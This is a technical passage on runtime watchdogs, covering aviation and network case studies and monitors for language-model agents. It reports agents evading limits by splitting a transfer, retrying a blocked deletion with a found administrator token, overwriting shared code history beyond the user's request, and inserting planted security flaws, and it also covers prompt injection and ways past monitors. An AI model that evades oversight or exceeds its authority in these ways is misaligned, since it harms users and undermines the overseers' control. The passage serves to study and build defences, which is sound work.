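The estimate of the state has to stay reliable whatever the new system does. Suppose engineers test a car's position estimate with software that corners gently, and find that the true position almost always falls within the estimated range. New software that corners hard makes the wheels slip, and the errors grow. The measured error rate then no longer applies, even though the watchdog hasn't changed. Wan and colleagues warn that conformal ranges calibrated on one system's behaviour do not by themselves carry over to other systems. Ranges based on fixed limits to the sensors' errors remain valid under new software, provided the limits hold however the car moves.

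Waiving the check when the watched system reports high confidence would save time but destroy the guarantee. A system that always reported maximum confidence would never be checked, so no limit on the risk below 100 per cent could hold for every watched system. Even a system that isn't dishonest can be confident and wrong. If training rewards it for getting its actions carried out, it could also learn to report high confidence because doing so gets them approved. The watchdog can still safely use confidence reports to narrow the set, by also refusing any action that the watched system reports being unsure about.

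The no-bypass condition matters just as much. If one command in 1,000 reaches the actuators without a check and the watched system makes all of those commands unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 1,000 commands is 63 per cent, even if the check is perfect. A more capable system may find routes that its predecessor never used, such as a maintenance port, another program with access to the same machine, or an operator it can persuade to switch the watchdog off. AI agents left their intended limits in tests in 2026, so designers cannot take this condition for granted.

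The theorem also covers only one watchdog on one path to the actuators. Several watchdogs on separate paths would need a new analysis, because what one can safely accept may depend on what the others accept. For example, two watchdogs guarding separate withdrawals from the same account might each approve a payment that the account could cover, but the two payments together could overdraw it.

If all the conditions hold, engineers can retrain or replace the watched system without making a new safety case. A poor replacement will trigger the fallback more often. Changing the watched system also can't help the watchdog distinguish situations that look the same to it.

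### One fault in two places

The bound adds the chances of failure, so it holds even if the failures tend to happen together. A more optimistic calculation multiplies them. If the watched system causes 10 dangerous events a year and the watchdog fails in one of every 1,000, this gives an expected 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century.

This is right only if the watchdog is no more likely to fail during a dangerous event than at any other time. Suppose that 2 per cent of the events come from a fault that also disables the watchdog, such as the loss of a power supply that both systems use. The expected number of accidents per year is then

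$$10 \times \left(0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001\right) \approx 0.21,$$

or about one every five years. The 2 per cent is an assumption, but the calculation shows how even a small overlap can dominate the result. Making the watchdog ten times more reliable would reduce the figure only to 0.20. Halving the share of events with a common fault would reduce it to 0.11.

Separate power supplies, processors and sensors reduce the overlap. But a fault can get through even when designers have separated a great deal, as happened on Qantas flight 72. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had automatic protections that acted as a watchdog over the pilots. These protections pushed the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, became high enough to risk a stall.

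On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units that supplied flight data began to send short spikes of false values, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched down, hard enough to throw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

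The flight computers compared the three units' readings and normally used the average of the first two as the angle of attack. If either of those differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings without that check. This worked for a single spike, but on flight 72 a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The ATSB describes a simulation in which the computers averaged a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a correct one of 2.3, and so acted as if the angle were 26 degrees. Two protective mechanisms together moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

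Each flight computer also had a second channel that repeated the calculations of the first. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels from the same specification. This gave some protection against a programmer's mistake, but none against a mistake in the specification, since both channels followed the same flawed rule. (A language model watching another could similarly share its blind spots if both had learned from similar data.) Small timing differences between the channels did make the computers report faults, and control passed to another computer. That computer used the same rule, and less than three minutes after the first pitch-down it commanded a second, weaker one.

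The ATSB found that Airbus had accidentally introduced the flaw in the early 1990s, while redesigning the rule to fix a problem found in flight tests. The company's safety assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit. The unit's manufacturer had not identified this kind of failure either, and the unit's built-in tests did not mark the false angles as invalid. Investigators never established what set off the spikes. At least 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened, which made the injuries worse.

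This was the only known case in which the flaw had pitched an aircraft down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate was within the limit in the certification rules for an event of this severity. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for readings that oscillate.

The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused the loss of the aircraft, partly because the protections had limited power. One did not operate at low speed or with the landing gear down, and below 500 feet the other acted only if the high reading lasted two seconds. A watchdog that can act on false data needs similar limits on its actions, although they also restrict what it can do in a real emergency.

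### What a watchdog must be able to observe

The other two units on flight 72 worked normally throughout, so the computers had enough information to identify the false readings. In other systems, the remaining sensors may not provide enough, particularly if someone is tampering with the measurements and can make them look plausible.

If two thermometers in the same tank show 20 and 90 degrees, at least one is false, but there is no way to tell which. With three, the two that agree must be right, as long as no more than one is false. To withstand $q$ false thermometers, the watchdog needs at least $2q + 1$, so that the true readings always outnumber the false ones. Equivalently, removing any $2q$ of them must leave at least one.

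Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, extends this condition to systems whose sensors measure different things. His example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, the areas that separate antennas serve. The watchdog relies partly on measurements from phones, which an attacker might own. He considers a watchdog that intervenes only once the system has actually left a set region. Such a watchdog can guarantee safety against $q$ corrupted measurements if and only if, after removing any $2q$ measurements, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity.

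The "if and only if" assumes measurements without random noise, a watchdog that responds without delay, and an accurate linear model of the network. It also assumes that the watched system can cause the dangerous states that the measurements fail to reveal. By this standard, three sensors that measure the same thing are enough to withstand one false reading. Flight 72 roughly met that condition, so meeting it does not ensure that the watchdog's software will use the readings well.

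The watchdog does not need to work out the whole state. In a simulated ring of six cells, it could withstand one corrupted measurement when the bound applied to every cell individually, two when it applied to only one cell, and three when it applied to the total load. But applying the bound to three cells brought no improvement over covering all six, so designers have to calculate the benefit for each bound.

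Measurements that the attacker cannot alter help more. With three trusted counters inside the base stations, the watchdog could withstand two corrupted measurements if an attacker might reach any channel, including the counters. If the designers could be sure that the attacker could not reach the counters, it could withstand the corruption of all six measurements from phones, because the three counters were enough to determine the state. With only two trusted counters, the watchdog could withstand only one corrupted measurement, whether or not the attacker could reach the counters.

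A watchdog without enough information can still keep the system safe by stepping in whenever any state that fits the measurements is too close to the limit, as Wan and colleagues' design does. In a simulated attack, the load under this watchdog strayed at most 58 per cent of the way from its target to the limit. A watchdog that relied on a single misleading estimate of the state never stepped in, and the load strayed more than 50 times as far as the limit allowed.

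Because the watchdog is cautious, an attacker who can push the system towards its limit can force the fallback to take over at will. The fallback therefore has to be able to run for as long as an attack lasts, and it has to be strong enough to keep the system within its limits. In another simulation, where every measurement was accurate, Al-Eryani added real demand to one cell. The watchdog stepped in correctly each time, but the fallback kept the network within its limits with two extra sessions per period and failed to do so with five.

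All the figures for corrupted measurements come from one small simulated network, and Al-Eryani defends the mechanisms rather than the particular numbers. He also shows that a designer could easily get such a number wrong. When he estimated the model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14 per cent led the standard test to indicate that the watchdog could withstand three corrupted measurements, when it could withstand only one. The error made some states look distinguishable when the differences between them were far too small to detect in practice. He recommends ignoring differences below a stated minimum, which gave the right answer in this case.

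Some designs supervise software agents by comparing each agent's reports with what the other agents predict. Al-Eryani points out that such a watchdog has no measurement of its own that an attacker cannot influence, so it cannot guarantee safety against even one corrupted channel. He tested such a scheme with five simulated agents. When one agent's report was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. In another test, the measurements behind the reports were false, and all five agents correctly reported what those measurements implied. Their reports were consistent, and no score fell below 0.48 even though the network left its safe region.

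## Applying the design to language-model agents

A car's watchdog can calculate a stopping distance because the same equations of motion apply whoever is driving. There are no such equations for agents that edit files, send messages and call tools, and how much harm a command does can depend on where it is run. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has to free space on a database's backup volume. It finds a folder called "active", assumes the name refers to backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the database's only current restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a watchdog that checked only validity and permission would allow it.

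The watchdog could catch this deletion only if it knew what the folder was for. It may also have no safe state to return to, as the half-finished password change showed. Most designers therefore check each proposed action directly against the bounds instead of trying to compute a recoverable set for the agent. They also lose the proof by induction, because an action can pass the check and still leave the agent where every option, including stopping, does damage.

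The easiest option is to write the bounds into the agent's own instructions and rely on it to follow them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 model in episodes designed to lead it into breaking a policy. Even with the policy in its instructions, the agent made forbidden tool calls in 13 to 15 per cent of the episodes. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because the limit was $1,000 per transaction, but when it had a transfer tool, it got around the limit by sending $1,000 twice.

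A separate watchdog takes this decision away from the agent. Designs differ in how much judgement the watchdog needs, from looking up a record to estimating what a user meant.

### Rules that run outside the model

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE, which can allow or block an email based on what went into it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to email an outsider.

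FORGE records each event and the earlier events that may have influenced it. It marks the supplier's document as untrusted and the file as secret, and both marks spread to everything that depends on them. The rule for an action $a$ is

$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Deny}(a).$$

The email carries both marks, so the monitor blocks it. An email that drew only on a public document would pass. Rewording the instruction would not help the attacker, because the rule does not depend on the wording.

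The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every action, the record of influences is complete, and the policy matches what the user wants. The monitor can also be very cautious. If the record counts everything the agent has read as a possible influence, an agent that has opened one untrusted page and one secret file can't email any outsider for the rest of the session, even to confirm a lunch. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), an earlier version of the system raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent, with no violations in the runs it monitored.

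Writing such rules by hand takes work for every new policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to draft the rules from a company's written policy, then enforces them with an ordinary program. Under one airline policy, for example, customers cannot change basic economy flights. The model must express this as a rule that blocks a particular tool when a condition holds, and it picks the condition from a fixed list that people prepared. It drafts the rules five times. A program then checks each draft against the list of tools, repairs or rejects drafts that cannot work, and keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced.

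This check matters because the gate enforces every rule it is given, including bad ones. An online shop's policy required agents to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation, and the model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. The blocked tools included the only two that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. For the airline, 29 of the 79 draft rules had structural faults, and only ten rules remained after the program merged duplicates.

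A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by running the rules on recorded conversations. In tasks that an agent without a gate had completed successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

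Suppose the airline's agent proposes to change the flights on a reservation. The gate holds the call and looks up the cabin class in the results of earlier tool calls. If the ticket is basic economy, the gate returns an error that includes the rule and the policy sentence behind it, and the agent can try something else. Each decision takes microseconds. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so if a hidden instruction leads the agent to claim that the customer has approved a payment, the claim has no effect. An approval covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying.

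When a fact is missing, the gate's response depends on whether the rule requires something or forbids it. A rule that requires the customer's confirmation blocks the call if the gate has no record of one, whereas a rule that forbids changes to basic economy tickets lets the call through if the gate has no record of the cabin. Yu and colleagues therefore write rules about confirmation and authorisation as requirements, so that the gate blocks by default.

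Researchers tested the gate on a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with a fairly small open model as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because using the gate's own rules would have been circular.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
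| Airline: tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Retail: tasks completed with no violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Blocking actions helped the airline agent because a forbidden change corrupts the database and so fails the task. The rise from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent could be due to chance, though the gate clearly improved how often the agent completed the same task in every one of two, three or four trials. The airline agent made 116 changes with the gate, against 353 without it. The retail agent made almost as many with the gate as without it, so the retail result is better evidence that a gate can remove violations without stopping the work. All three authors work for the company that built the system, and nobody had independently repeated the tests.

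The gate interfered more with ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. In the banking tests, the rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. The share of successful attacks fell from 46.5 per cent to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. One task it could no longer complete was paying a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The gate cannot distinguish this payment from an attack in which a file supplies the attacker's account number, so it has to refuse both or allow both. Wan and colleagues proved this limit for situations that a watchdog cannot tell apart. In tests on a workplace chat system, one repair to a rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also cut the completion of ordinary tasks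 from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

Fixed rules have an advantage against a persistent agent because repeating a request doesn't change the result. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written instructions with an enforced gate for four coding agents. One agent tried a blocked deletion command seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused each attempt. The gate refused something in only 5 of 90 steps, and agents without a gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These events were too rare to show much about how the four agents compare.

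*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes that fixed gates help only where the system's records settle whether an action breaks the policy, the tool would otherwise carry out the action, and the agent's tasks lead it to try. The records may have to cover much more than the action itself. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests models on 60 risky cases in which the action alone does not reveal the violation. Without the policy in their instructions, the models went ahead in 54 to 59 of them. The split transfer is a simple example, since each $1,000 payment is within the limit. A rule that totals the day's transfers would catch it, as the morphine pump does with recent doses, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

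### A model that approves each action

When a user asks an agent to tidy up old branches of a project's code, a watchdog cannot determine from records whether the user wanted the agent to delete the shared copies too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a watchdog that uses a language model to make such judgements, and reports how often they are wrong.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic worries that they stop reading them. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview in March of a mode in which a model decides instead. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check, because the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier.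 It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot argue for its own approval, and an instruction hidden in a web page does not reach the classifier. But the classifier also misses some useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

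Anthropic measured both kinds of error using harmless actions from its employees' normal use and real cases of overeager actions. In the overeager cases, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Needless interventions (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed dangers (52 real overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
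| Missed dangers (1,000 artificial attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage works like a smaller margin, removing most of the needless interventions but more than doubling the missed dangers. The 17 per cent figure is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

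When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the program if no user is present. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 only after about 5,000 checked actions. The limit also restricts retries. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts would pass is 43 per cent.

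Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered more than 50 requests refused only about 5 per cent of the time. Engineers guarding their own systems might do better, since the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. But the decline over a session suggests that asking a person to approve every action is a weak fallback.

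The same report covers two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to attack three Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions, and none succeeded. The second test provides little evidence about the watchdog, because even without it, only 0.09 per cent of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

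BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary, describes a harsher stress test of 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky its surroundings were. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8 per cent of the acceptable ones. Of the 253 actions, 93 were of kinds that never go to the classifier. Among the rest, the miss rate was still 70.3 per cent. The scenarios were much harder than ordinary work, so the result does not contradict the 17 per cent figure, but it shows that a miss rate measured on one mix of actions may not apply to another.

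Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, reports that by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan.

### Adding up the objections of weaker models

Instead of relying on one classifier's yes or no, Overman and Bayati combine the opinions of several weaker models in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. In each state $s$, the agent offers a few candidate actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$, which measures how much it prefers that action. One candidate, the baseline $a_0$, is a cautious default such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Each overseer $i$ gives every candidate a score $q_i(s,a)$. The penalty for an action adds up how far the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline:

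$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

The system then carries out the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the level of caution, and the conformal rule adjusts it after each outcome. Suppose an agent offers three versions of a code change.

| Version | Utility | Penalty | Value at $\lambda = 0$ | Value at $\lambda = 0.3$ | Value at $\lambda = 0.7$ |
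|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With caution set to 0, the system selects the ambitious version. It selects the moderate version at 0.3 and the baseline at 0.7. The overseers don't have to agree on the best version or understand the agent's plan. But because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes a version that they all consider safer than the baseline as much as one that they consider more dangerous by the same amount.

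The guarantee requires the overseers to react to anything harmful. If they give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline, no value of $\lambda$ will stop the agent from choosing it. If they react only weakly, $\lambda$ must be larger to stop it. When the agent prefers a harmful action to the baseline by at most $B$, and the penalty for such an action is at least $\kappa$, the system is safe once $\lambda$ reaches $B/\kappa$, which is 60 for $B = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 0.01$. At a step size of 0.3, the proof would then guarantee only that the rate of harm over the first 300 tasks is at most 67 percentage points above the target.

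Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem. The shortest attempt, which used one to four rounds of work, was the baseline. The longest used nine to twelve rounds, and utility increased with the number of rounds. In about half the problems, the agent had secret instructions to insert a security flaw into the longest attempt. The overseers were ten separate calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Each received the patch and four random files from the project, but no information about what kind of flaw to expect.

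| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but its gains were small relative to its errors. With a 5 per cent target, it solved seven more problems than the baseline alone and accepted 15 flawed patches.

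The overseers' judgement also seems to have contributed little. On the figures in the table, ignoring the overseers and using the longest attempt on a random one in 11 problems, with the baseline on the others, would also give 5 per cent flawed patches. It would solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the method did. An inspector who recognised every flaw could use the longest attempt whenever it was clean, and would solve almost 20 per cent with no flawed patches if flawed and clean attempts solve problems equally often. Most of the reduction in flaws therefore came from using the agent's best work less often. Consistent with this, Overman and Bayati found that the method also stayed near its target with a single overseer.

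The method adapted well when the chance of a secret instruction jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. The rate of flawed patches stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while the rate under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went far above it.

A second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five overseers running on Haiku 4.5 each looked for one kind of problem, such as harm or dishonesty. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5 per cent without oversight. With targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, the rate was 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent respectively. The average reward with the 15 per cent target was 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 without oversight, while taking the safest choice at every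 step earned 35.0. However, the weaker models relied on the stronger model to identify the choice with the fewest violations, which served as the baseline.

In the programming test, the researchers knew which patches were flawed because they had arranged for the flaws, so they could give the conformal rule this information. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice it may arrive rarely or come from another fallible judge. They also acknowledge that the method assumes a harmless baseline, which can be hard to find in some settings.

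### How far a weaker overseer can reach

Ten calls to the same model may all miss the same thing. He and Yu warn that models with similar training data or instructions can fail together, so they use a panel of different models in different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and let some roles veto a change. On test scenarios they wrote themselves, a single model approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. If errors were independent, three models that each had an error rate of 18.5 per cent would all be wrong about 0.6 per cent of the time. The panel's result suggests that diversity and vetoes helped a great deal, but these figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where different models may be most likely to share a mistake.

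Diversity does not settle what happens when the watched system is much more capable than every overseer. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between unequal players and rate them with Elo scores, as in chess. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to win about ten of every 11 points. With a gap of that size in general ability, they estimate these rates of successful oversight:

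| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. They also vary widely between tasks, so a capability gap alone does not determine whether oversight works. Debate gives the overseer at least one advantage that a watchdog inspecting code lacks, since each debater has a reason to point out what the other is hiding.

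Later experiments mostly compare particular models instead of measuring the effect of a widening gap. In the programming test, a smaller model held a stronger one to a chosen rate of flaws, though more by restricting its choices than by finding the flaws. In *AgentPolicyForge*, three ready-made models acting as guards, including Haiku 4.5 and the newer GPT-6-luna, let through between 10 and 17 per cent of forbidden actions. A guard trained for the task let through about 8 per cent, which suggests that specialised training can make up for some lack of general ability. Theorists also proved in 2025 that some filters with much less computing power than the model they guard cannot reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

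By contrast, a fixed rule that checks a payment's account number against a list works the same however capable the agent is, though a more capable agent may find a way to get a number onto the list or to move money without a payment. A capability gap therefore matters most where the watchdog has to judge what an action means.

### Which bounds anyone can check

Developers often call all these watchdogs "guardrails". In *New white paper* (2024), the University of York asks whether this is an over-simple view of controlling AI risks, and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed controls. Engineers put a road guardrail at an edge they have surveyed, and they know roughly what weight and speed it can withstand, but for many bounds on an agent's behaviour, nobody has worked out where the limit lies.

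| Bound | What the watchdog has to establish | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts the user has named or paid before | Whether the number is in the records | A fixed rule |
| Send outsiders nothing that draws on both secret files and untrusted text | What the agent read beforehand | A fixed rule and a complete log, with some harmless messages blocked |
| Get confirmation before each change | Whether the user agreed, and to what | A fixed rule, once people settle how much one "yes" covers |
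| Do nothing beyond the user's request | What the user meant | A model's judgement |
| Do not mislead the customer | What is true and what the customer will understand | No generally accepted test |

Even the confirmation bound is less definite than it looks. Yu and colleagues had a leading model recheck 160 of the agents' changes, including 60 that the hand-written rules had counted as violations. The model disagreed with the rules on 77, and 24 of those disagreements were about whether one "yes" could cover several changes that the agent had announced together. If it can, the violation rate for the airline agent without a gate falls from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent. A better checker could not settle this question, because the policy does not specify the answer.

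The same review shows why fixed rules should handle whatever they can. In 30 of the disagreements, the reviewing model was wrong about facts that the records settled. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline for cancellation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that language models should not be used to automate consequential safety decisions. In its system for engineering and space operations, a rules engine checks each action against numerical limits with units attached, and the final decision rests on validated physics. This works for quantities such as a spacecraft's distance from debris, but there is no unit for measuring how much a request to tidy up permits.

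It is hard to tell from an action alone whether it is permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guard models by placing the same operation in four different authorisation contexts. A guard that looked only at the operation would give the same answer in all four, so it would be wrong in at least one whenever the right answers differed.

Designers can sometimes replace a bound that is hard to check with a stricter one that a program can check, as they can when a recoverable set is too hard to compute. For example, a company that cannot define "confidential" precisely enough for a rule can forbid its agents to send outsiders anything that draws on certain folders. The rule will block some harmless messages, and it will miss a secret that someone saved in the wrong folder. Bounds on what an agent says may have no such substitute. Yu and colleagues leave these bounds out of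 their system, so their gate can stop an agent from issuing a forbidden refund but not from promising one.

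## Testing a watchdog and judging whether it is ready

A gate that blocks forbidden refunds in a demonstration may still miss others later. Before people rely on a watchdog, someone other than its designers should review the evidence that it works. Safety engineers present this evidence in an assurance case, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* describes as an organised set of claims, evidence and arguments (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024).

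### The order of review

A reviewer should start with the bounds, then examine the fallback, the switching logic, the timing, the sensors, and what happens when the watchdog fails. The bounds come first because a proof that the fallback stays within them is useless if they are wrong.

A watchdog for a taxiing aircraft illustrates most of these steps. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace built it around a neural network that steers by estimating the position of the centre line from camera images. The aircraft has to stay on the runway or taxiway, and it should not stop on a runway needlessly. The watchdog measures the first bound as a distance from the centre line. A reviewer should also look for missing bounds. These two don't cover collisions with other aircraft, so something else has to prevent those.

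The watchdog can order the aircraft to slow down or halt. The designers must show that, wherever the watchdog might order a halt, the aircraft would stop before leaving the pavement. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the watchdog time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless stops.

Switching logic is often small enough to prove correct. The Collins engineers used software to generate theirs from a formal specification, with a proof that it met the specification. The reviewer still has to read the specification, because the proof cannot show whether a rule is missing from it.

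To judge timing, the reviewer needs to know the longest possible delay between a sensor reading and the machine's response. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) compares the computation times of four kinds of watchdog on one docking problem. Average times from such a comparison help in choosing a design, but a watchdog that is fast on average can still respond too late in a crowded scene where it has to act.

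The taxiing watchdog has three ways to estimate its position without the neural network. It uses satellite positioning by default, conventional image processing if that is likely to be more accurate, and inertial sensors if neither is available. The reviewer should ask for tests in which each source fails or gives false readings. Some sensors can also help to check their own readings. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to test whether redundant measurements are consistent with a single position.

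The designers should also trace where every input comes from. According to Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, safety certification standards prohibit a safety component from using unverifiable machine-learning output. They propose an exception that would let a self-driving car's watchdog use the lane markings detected by the driving software, because the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. Using the markings could make the watchdog less cautious. But both detectors may use the same sensor readings, so a reviewer should check how a dirty lens would affect each.

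Finally, designers need to list the ways the watchdog can fail and what the machine does in each case. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for missing "heartbeat" signals, which components send to show that they are running, and for data outside a reasonable range. If the heartbeat stops, a taxiing aircraft can halt, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the F-16 system switches itself off and leaves the pilot in control.

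### What designers can prove and what they have to test

Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" A second watchdog could check the first, but it would need a third to check it. Designers usually avoid this regress by making the watchdog simple enough to prove correct.

Bansal and colleagues give a short proof for a watchdog that offers the driving software a second chance. If the software proposes an unsafe action, the watchdog sends back the limits that the action would break and asks for another. If the new action also fails the check, the watchdog uses its own safe action. The proof has three assumptions:

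- Any action that passes the check really is safe.
- The car starts in a state where the watchdog has a safe action available, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The car is operating in conditions where the other two assumptions hold.

The watchdog can carry out only the original action, the revised action or its own. It carries out either of the first two only if that action has passed the check, and its own action is assumed to be safe, so the car always carries out a safe action.

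Designers can try to prove the first two assumptions for a mathematical model of the car. Whether the real road fits the model is a matter for testing. For example, the watchdog's laser sensor is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ only if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

$$y \geq kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the detection program. Suppose $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres. The sensor is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high only within 30 metres. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop in that distance from at most 18.3 m/s, or about 66 km/h. The calculation is exact, but only measurements can show whether $k$ and $b$ stay the same in fog.

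Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to organise such proofs. Designers verify each component separately and state what it guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs. A reviewer can then check that another component's guarantee or a test supports each assumption. Tests can also expose mistakes in the formal model. Zheng and colleagues propose using failures found in testing to refine the formal work, and test results to set the watchdog's thresholds.

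Formal analysis sometimes finds a fault in the watched system too, if that system is small enough. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of a neural network for avoiding other aircraft, which found a case where the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. But Cofer considers complex vision networks still too hard to verify to the highest levels of assurance.

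### Testing with a deliberately bad watched system

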